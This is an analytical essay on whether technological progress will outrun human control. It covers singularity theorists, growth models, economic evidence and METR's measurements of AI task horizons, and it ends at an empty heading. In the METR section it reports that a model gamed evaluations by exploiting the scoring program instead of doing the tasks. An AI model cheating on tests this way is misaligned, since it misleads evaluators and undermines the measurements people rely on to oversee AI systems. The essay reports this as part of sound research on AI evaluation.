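# Will technological progress, including quantum computing, accelerate beyond human control?

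## The claim and the shapes that growth can take

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Those who expect it usually argue that technology has sped up throughout history and is still speeding up, and that machines that help design better machines will make it change too fast for laws, institutions or individuals to keep up. Popular versions of the argument add that quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states and can solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines, will speed up progress further. The idea dates from the 1950s. Since then, mathematicians, novelists and the heads of AI companies have used the word "singularity" to mean different things.

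### Four early statements

The earliest known statement of the claim is second-hand. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on game theory and early electronic computers, died in 1957. In a long memorial article, *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long and gives no mechanism or date, nor does it mention intelligent machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Near an "essential" singularity, a function comes close to every possible value, so no trend leads up to it. Ulam did not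 say whether he chose the adjective with this in mind. He recorded that von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War had mostly come true, but that his fear of an almost immediate calamity afterwards had not.

Passages in von Neumann's own 1955 essay for the magazine Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*, emphasise the limits set by the world's size and political organisation more than the speed of invention. He described a "rapidly maturing crisis" that arose because the world in which technology had to develop had become "both undersized and underorganized". Earlier industrial growth could spread over new territory, but by mid-century that room had run out. In another passage, reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he argued that inhibiting one obnoxious technology or another would not resolve the crisis, because the parts of technology are so intertwined that only a halt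 to all of it would work.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for accelerating progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. He also favoured building one early, stating in his opening sentence that human survival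 depends on it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, turned Good's loop into a warning at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw several possible routes, including computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Once minds greater than human ones drive progress, he argued, people must discard their existing models of the future, and change becomes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He did not count fast progress without superhuman minds, which he thought would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If his forecast failed, he wrote, hardware performance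 would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and people would have very powerful machines that never "woke up".

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, centred the case on acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (A rate that doubles exactly every ten years gives about 14,800. The larger figure fits his claim that the acceleration is also accelerating.) Progress, he wrote, "will literally get out of our control". By "our" he meant people as they are now, and he expected them to merge with their machines and carry on as one civilisation. *Machines of Loving Grace*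 gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted these ideas into schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Kurzweil's school holds, in its strong form, that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. Good's school holds that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The mild versions support each other, since all of them expect large and unfamiliar change, but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 means predicting a world that Vinge thinks is unpredictable, and assuming a steady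 pace that Good's loop would break. A smooth exponential trend in past data favours Kurzweil's school, but it is weak evidence either way about a loop that may not have started.

### The argument as a set of premises

The popular claim borrows from all four men. Written out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Technological progress is accelerating and is not slowing down.
2. Progress can feed on itself, because new technology speeds up the making of newer technology.
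3. People can steer technology only at a limited speed.
4. Quantum computing adds to the acceleration.
5. Therefore progress will escape human control.

The conclusion that progress will accelerate beyond human control requires a limit on how fast people can steer it. If lawmakers, regulators and engineers could speed up as fast as the technology does, perhaps by using it, no amount of acceleration would make it outpace them. The conclusion also requires progress to exceed that limit at some point, which could happen in more than one way.

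The obvious way for technology to outrun human control is to accelerate for long enough, but it could also do so without accelerating. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists a "linear takeover", in which one kind of growth outpaces another even if neither accelerates. For example, if legislators take ten years to settle the rules for a new technology, can handle only one at a time, and face a new one every five years, their backlog grows by one every decade even though the pace of invention is constant.

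Whether progress can feed on itself is a separate question from whether it has accelerated so far. Good and Vinge could accept that progress has not accelerated and still expect a runaway once machines do the designing. Progress could also have accelerated for centuries only because more people and money went into it, without the feedback loop Good described. So evidence that progress has recently slowed undermines the claim of past acceleration but not the claim of feedback. The feedback claim has its own weakness, because the fact that progress can feed on itself shows only that an escape from human control is possible. Concluding that it will happen requires feedback of a certain strength.

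The premise about quantum computing is the only one that could be removed without changing the argument's form. Quantum computing would only add speed to an acceleration that the other premises must already establish, and it does not affect how fast people can steer technology. It would matter much more if progress on ordinary chips were running out and quantum machines were the only replacement. The last step also rests on an unstated assumption that people who cannot match the pace of technology have lost control of it. Whether that is true depends on what control means.

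### Linear, exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Accelerating" can describe several kinds of growth, which lead to very different futures. Let A be the level of technology on some scale, A₀ its starting level, and dA/dt its rate of increase at time t.

- Linear growth adds the same amount every year: dA/dt = c, so A = A₀ + ct.
- Exponential growth adds an amount proportional to the level already reached: dA/dt = rA, so A = A₀e^(rt). Its doubling time, the time that the quantity takes to double, is constant at about 0.69/r.
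- Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that itself rises with the level. In the simplest case dA/dt = rA², so A = A₀/(1 − rA₀t). The bottom of that fraction falls to zero at t = 1/(rA₀), and there the formula reaches infinity.
- Logistic growth follows an S-shape. It begins like an exponential and flattens under a ceiling K: dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K), so A = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−rt)). It rises fastest when A is half of K.

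Each curve in the table starts at a level of 1 and uses r = 0.05, which for the exponential means growth of 5% a year, compounded continuously. The linear curve adds 0.05 a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Shape | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 148 |
| Logistic | 1.64 | 2.55 | 2.67 | 60 |
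| Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 20.0 | infinite | no value |

After one year the exponential and hyperbolic curves differ by just over 0.1 per cent. The exponential doubles about every 14 years and reaches 2.7 times its starting value in year 20. The hyperbolic curve, dA/dt = 0.05A², doubles by year 10 and again by years 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 20.

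Any exponent above 1 in that equation leads to infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = 0.05A^(1+k), with k above zero, A becomes infinite at year 20/k. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports a similar tendency across a range of growth models: even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. But this can take a long time when the increasing returns are small. A becomes infinite at year 200 if k = 0.1, and at year 2,000 if k = 0.01.

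Whether progress that feeds on itself grows hyperbolically depends on the details of the feedback loop. In Kurzweil's basic model, computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computer power, which produces exponential growth. He gets a steeper curve by adding spending that grows exponentially, but that curve is also finite at every date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec changed one assumption, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed instead of adding to it. His equations still give an ordinary exponential if people supply the knowledge at a steady rate, but if computers supply all of it, speed follows V = −1/t, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at time zero.

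### What an infinity in a formula means

The best-known test of a hyperbolic forecast comes from population research. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that they fitted twenty-four estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958, to dN/dt = aN^(1+k), the same form as the worked example, and got a k of about 1. The formula did well for a time, and Willms notes that the population in 1994 was higher than it predicted, but in 2026 the world has only a little over eight billion people. Using data up to 2023, Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* found a hyperbolic stretch from about 1700 whose extrapolation reaches infinity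 in 2030.

Von Foerster used the equation as an illustration, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, and did not expect an infinite population either. The equation's curve doubles in half the time remaining before its end date. With one year left, the population would have to double in six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. The formula assumes that a larger population always grows at a higher percentage rate, and that assumption has to fail well before the date. Any hyperbolic fit to technology or output must likewise stop describing the world before it reaches infinity, so it does not predict an infinite quantity of anything. Growth might then level off, as in *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, which adds a logistic term to von Foerster's equation and fits the population data reasonably well. It might also stay very fast for a while under some other rule, and the fitted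 curve does not show which will happen.

### Why an exponential has no point of escape

Exponential growth has no end date, and it multiplies the level by the same factor in every period of equal length. At 5% a year, the level grows by a factor of 2.7 every twenty years. The point where the curve appears to turn upward depends on how the chart's axes are drawn. Kurzweil accepts this. He describes the Singularity as a "nearly vertical phase" that looks like a rupture to people today, but in which growth rates stay finite. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, and that the transition was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

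Any date at which exponential progress escapes must therefore come from comparing it with something else, which in this argument is the speed of human steering. Suppose that people can absorb one unit of change a year. The exponential in the table passes that speed in year 60. If people's capacity also starts at one unit but grows by 3% a year, the exponential passes it in year 150. If capacity grows by 5% a year, the exponential never passes it. The technology is the same in all three cases, so the different results come entirely from assumptions about institutions.

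An S-curve can still grow faster than people can keep up with for decades if its ceiling is high enough. With a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve in the table grows by more than one unit a year from about year 73 to year 111, then drops below that rate. With a ceiling of 50, it never grows that fast.

Early data are a poor guide to the ceiling's height, because the braking factor 1 − A/K is almost exactly 1 while A is small compared with K. After twenty years, the exponential in the example stands at 2.72, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 at 2.71, and one with a ceiling of 100 at 2.67. To notice the lower ceiling, an observer would have to distinguish annual growth of 4.87% from growth of 5%, and few measures of technology are that precise. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth (2010)*, a student project at Stanford, cites the physicist Theodore Modis's view that in countless real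 cases, growth that first looked exponential has turned out to follow an S-curve. That is a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but it doesn't show when.

Kurzweil accepts that growth in any single method follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but argued that a new method takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, so that successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. He named three-dimensional chips, optical computing, crystalline computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as possible successors. The long-run trend therefore depends on a successor arriving in time, and data on the current method cannot show whether one will.

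## Whether technology as a whole is speeding up

### Computing prices and milestones

Kurzweil charted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century to show that new hardware has always arrived in time to succeed the old. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The chart covers five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Its points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would make a straight line. He calculated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

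Every estimate shows enormous gains in computing, but the evidence that the gains are accelerating is weaker. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built a similar series in 2001. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, he found an average improvement of 55% a year since 1940, with less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980. The pace therefore dropped for two decades and then recovered, whereas Kurzweil described doubling times that shortened steadily. An investor's update of Kurzweil's chart, *moores law over 125 years* (2023), puts the doubling time at one year for the past 35 years. A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, although the post calls the curve a double exponential.

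Data on computing, however good, describe only one industry. For technology in general, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots the gaps between major events in the history of life and technology, which shrink towards the present. Some of the data came from Theodore Modis, who now uses it to argue the opposite. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) explains how he made the list. He took events from thirteen sources, grouped them into 28 milestones beginning with the Big Bang, and assumed that all were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the gap before the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, one followed by a gap half as long must have added twice as much complexity.

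With this method, any clustering of milestones near the present looks like acceleration. But people who compile such lists know far more about the last century than about the tenth century, and many early inventions left no record. Their lists would therefore cluster near the present even if the rate of invention had been steady. Using thirteen sources does not correct this bias if all thirteen share it.

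Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones, and the two fit about equally well except at the latest point, which the exponential overestimated. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next two at around 2033 and 2078. Modis counts no new milestone on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the exponential has failed.

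That is reasonable evidence against the exponential, although Modis himself decides what counts, and the importance of a recent invention may take decades to become clear. His own curve is also open to doubt, because its whole second half is extrapolation. It places the midpoint of all growth in complexity since the Big Bang at 1990, the date of his last milestone. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that his belief in S-curves needs the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's belief in exponentials. It also reports Kurzweil's reply that the two men disagree only about how long the S-curves take to level off.

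### Population and ideas

Population figures go back much further than computing prices, and using them doesn't require deciding which inventions matter. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used them to test a theory of why progress might accelerate. An idea takes the same effort to discover however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. If the food supply also limits population, as Malthus argued, better technology soon leads to more people. Together the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic pattern that von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

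Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million BC, when there may have been 125,000 people, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. He found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population for most of that time. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it had reached 2%.

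Kremer also tested the theory on regions that had been isolated from one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. This evidence is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and land quality, and the model matched their ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre,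 compared with an estimate of 0.36.

The pattern broke down in the 1960s. Annual population growth fell from 2.0% in that decade to 1.8% in the 1980s, and was about 1% by 2020. Kremer extended his model to allow for this. In the extended version, people have fewer children once they become rich enough. But if progress sped up because there were more and more people to have ideas, slower population growth should eventually slow progress down, unless a larger share of people do research or something other than people supplies the ideas.

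### World output since prehistory

Economic output is a broader measure than population, because since the industrial revolution better technology has made people richer as well as more numerous. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, version of May 2000) shows that three periods of steady exponential growth can closely fit estimates of world output since two million BC. The estimates are Brad DeLong's, with the oldest figures replaced by newer ones and the series extended further back. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, and was moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, in which output became infinite in 2004.

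In Hanson's account, growth is steady most of the time and occasionally jumps to a rate more than a hundred times faster. He calculated that if the next jump were the same size as earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. The abstract of a later version of his paper says the data "weakly" suggest such a growth mode within the next century, with a doubling time now measured in days. The evidence is weak because the forecast assumes that two or three past jumps are a guide to the next one. Growth has also been slower than the model predicted. In the model, the industrial growth mode, with output doubling every 6.3 years (more than 11% growth a year), was to become dominant in 2020. But world output took 19 years to double after 2000, longer than the 15 years or so that Hanson gave as the doubling time when he wrote.

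The most careful statistical treatment is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It fits one equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In this model, the growth rate depends on the level of output, and random shocks such as epidemics can push output off course. Roodman's preferred estimate is that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. The model fits most of history well, with observations usually falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047.

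Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it might either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he let production use up natural resources, his simulated economy shot up and then fell to zero. He also points out that in standard growth models, growth is steady only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. When every input depends on output, growth speeds up or dies away.

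Roodman's results depend partly on estimates, because nobody measured world output in 10,000 BC. Historians' estimates of ancient population agree closely, but DeLong warns in *20 Century* that this does not make them correct. Roodman explains that they agree because later authors copied or adjusted earlier estimates. For income, he assumed $400 a person, a subsistence level, in 10,000 BC and before. He filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population, so some of the pattern in the data comes from that assumption. In a crude test, however, multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moved the median year only to 2043 or 2050.

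The model fits less well in recent times, for which the data are much better. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came in progressively higher within the model's predicted range. From 1960 onwards it came in progressively lower, because growth did not accelerate as much as the equation required. Sixty years is a short part of a twelve-thousand-year series, and there have been slower stretches before. But a forecast of explosive growth by mid-century depends on the recent period being an exception to the long-run pattern.

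### The slowdown in productivity

The best-known case that progress has slowed is *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) by Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Gordon argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that cannot be repeated. In his view, computers and phones have changed a narrower part of daily life. His main measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, which economists use as a rough gauge of technology. By his figures, it grew in the United States by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004, during the computer and internet boom, then fell to 0.40% from 2004 to 2014.

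Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared Gordon's series with another and found that both rose to a peak in the 1950s and then fell. His own figure for 2000 to 2014, 1.0% a year, is higher than Gordon's for the last decade but still well below the peak. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil had predicted that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the 2000 rate, in the fourteen years to 2014, and another twenty in the following seven. He did not define a unit of progress, so nobody can test the claim directly, but US productivity shows no comparable acceleration.

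Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that productivity figures overlook much of what Silicon Valley produces, such as free apps and better devices. Nordhaus agrees that official statistics understate growth in some sectors, including mobile phones. But he points out that if computers were improving other industries in ways that statisticians had missed, those industries' measured productivity should have surged, and there had been no widespread surge.

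A simpler explanation for the falling percentages may be that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, as Philippon (2023) reports in *Additive Growth*. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Philippon finds that the yearly amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and otherwise stayed about the same. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts fit it too. If these papers are right, technology has sped up a few times in four centuries and advanced in a straight line in between. That resembles Hanson's sequence of jumps more than Kurzweil's continuous acceleration, though Hanson describes growth within each period as exponential.

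### Why research can get harder while progress continues

Chips improved exponentially for decades while economic growth slowed. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) offers a way to compare the two. The paper treats the growth rate as research effort multiplied by research productivity, which is the rate of progress per unit of effort. It estimates effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

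The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the beginning. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, and the growth rate stayed the same only because chip companies hired enough people to make up the difference. For the US economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The added effort did not fully offset that fall, and the two estimates imply that the economy's productivity growth fell by nearly half (23/41 is about 0.56).

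The size of these declines depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling of a chip's transistor count adds as many transistors as all previous doublings together. The average chip researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip's count as one in the early 1970s. Both measures are valid, but percentages are the relevant one here because claims of exponential or faster progress are about percentage growth.

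Growth does not have to slow when research productivity falls. In Roodman's model, growth can accelerate even when investment in technology yields less and less, because richer societies have more people and capital to put into it. But Bloom and his colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That is an increase of more than 5% a year, while world population is growing by about 1%. A country can manage this for a while by moving people into research from other work or by drawing on scientists abroad, but it cannot do so forever with human researchers alone.

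Citations give a separate reason to think progress is slowing. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by what later authors cited. The score moves towards +1 when later papers cite a work but not its sources, which it has apparently displaced, and towards −1 when they cite both, because the work has built on those sources. The average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science between 1945 and 2010, and by 79% to 92% for patents between 1980 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the average fell because the amount of other work grew.

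In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues then reported a flaw in the databases. Some works have no recorded references, although most of the original documents contain them. Any such work that is cited gets the maximum score of +1, because the databases cannot show later works citing its references as well. These entries are more common among older works, and Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to their becoming rarer. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they exclude these works. The dispute leaves the size of any decline uncertain and weakens the case for a slowdown. Citations are also only an indirect sign of technical progress, since citing habits can change for reasons unrelated to discovery.

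### Nordhaus's six tests

Most of these studies look for acceleration in the past. Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if it were approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. Cheap computing alone would not produce one, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace those inputs with computers and software, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth and computing eventually stops mattering to it. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of production, and growth speeds up because computers, unlike workers, can be manufactured.

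Nordhaus ran a simulation with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25, and computers and other capital that improved by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth rose beyond the range of his chart. Hanson observes in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

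| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Lower than in the 1950s | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
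| Information technology's share of capital rises | Rising, though computer hardware's share has recently fallen | Passed |
| Unmeasured gains show up in other industries | No broad surge | Failed |

The two positive results were weak. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth took off once capital received about 80% of income, and at the recent pace the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information technology's share of capital was more than a century away from the same threshold. Nordhaus added that some of the rise in capital's share may reflect housing or measurement errors. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and published the final version of the paper in 2021.

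The tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the present, since the data predate the language models that now write software and assist with research. His dates also assume that past trends continue in a straight line, but the trends curve in his own simulation. A technology that let computers replace skilled labour much more easily would raise the elasticity of substitution and make those dates obsolete. Its effects would still have to appear in the same statistics, so economists can repeat the tests as new data arrive.

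### What "not slowing" can mean

Someone who says that progress is not slowing may mean that technology is still improving, that each year adds as much as the last, or that the percentage growth rate has held up. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, world population grew by 674 million in the 1960s and by 883 million in the 1980s, even though its percentage growth rate was falling.

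| Measure | Amount added each year | Percentage growth | Percentage growth per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, early 1970s to 2014 | Rising fast | Steady | Falling |
| US productivity, 1950s to 2014 | Roughly steady, on Philippon's account | Falling | Falling |
| World population, 1960s to 1980s | Rising | Falling | Not applicable |

All three measures in the table kept rising, so technology is speeding up in the weakest sense. The argument for a runaway requires more, a percentage growth rate that holds steady or climbs, and US productivity does not meet that standard. Chips do, but only because the industry kept adding researchers. World output met it over thousands of years but has fallen short of the long-run curve since 1960. Whether growth returns to that curve depends largely on whether research effort can grow faster than the number of people available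 to do it, so much of the current debate is about AI that can do research.

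## How fast AI is advancing

AI ability has no natural unit, so any estimate of how fast it is advancing depends on the choice of test. The best-known test comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

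### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each model attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools.

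METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, which amounts to

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

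A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers, such as a freelance contractor on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

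### The series and its ceiling

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for most of METR's series. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
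| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above that length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. To find it, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says that many of the human times for long tasks are guesses, because nobody has timed a person doing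 them.

To try to stay ahead of this problem, METR (2026) raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models on the larger set. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. Changing the tasks also changes the scores. METR's figure for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours on the larger set, although the model was the same.

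A model can sometimes cheat to get a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its result depended on how METR treated those runs. Metavert gives the model's time horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress when the horizon doubles every four months. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

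METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

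### Seven months, four months or 89 days

Three estimates of the doubling time are in circulation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at four months. METR's January 2026 update calculated 89 days for models released since 2024, although it did so before correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting that March. The estimates sound fairly close, but they compound. This is what happens to a one-hour horizon:

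| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 17 hours | 295 hours |

After two years, the slowest rate gives a model that can do a long day's work, and the fastest gives one that can do more than seven working weeks.

Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months on average. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 gives a range of 2.1 to 4.7 months for the doubling time. That whole range is below seven months, so the speed-up is probably real, but two models are weak evidence for choosing between four months and 89 days.

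Errors in the human times mostly leave the trend intact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times, and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A plausible systematic error could, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length could. This might happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, for example, and the analysis could not test for that.

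Task length may also be an uneven measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this 2-to-30-minute range, so progress in 2023 and 2024 looks smaller than the chart suggests, and progress since then looks larger by comparison.

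### Fast progress and accelerating progress

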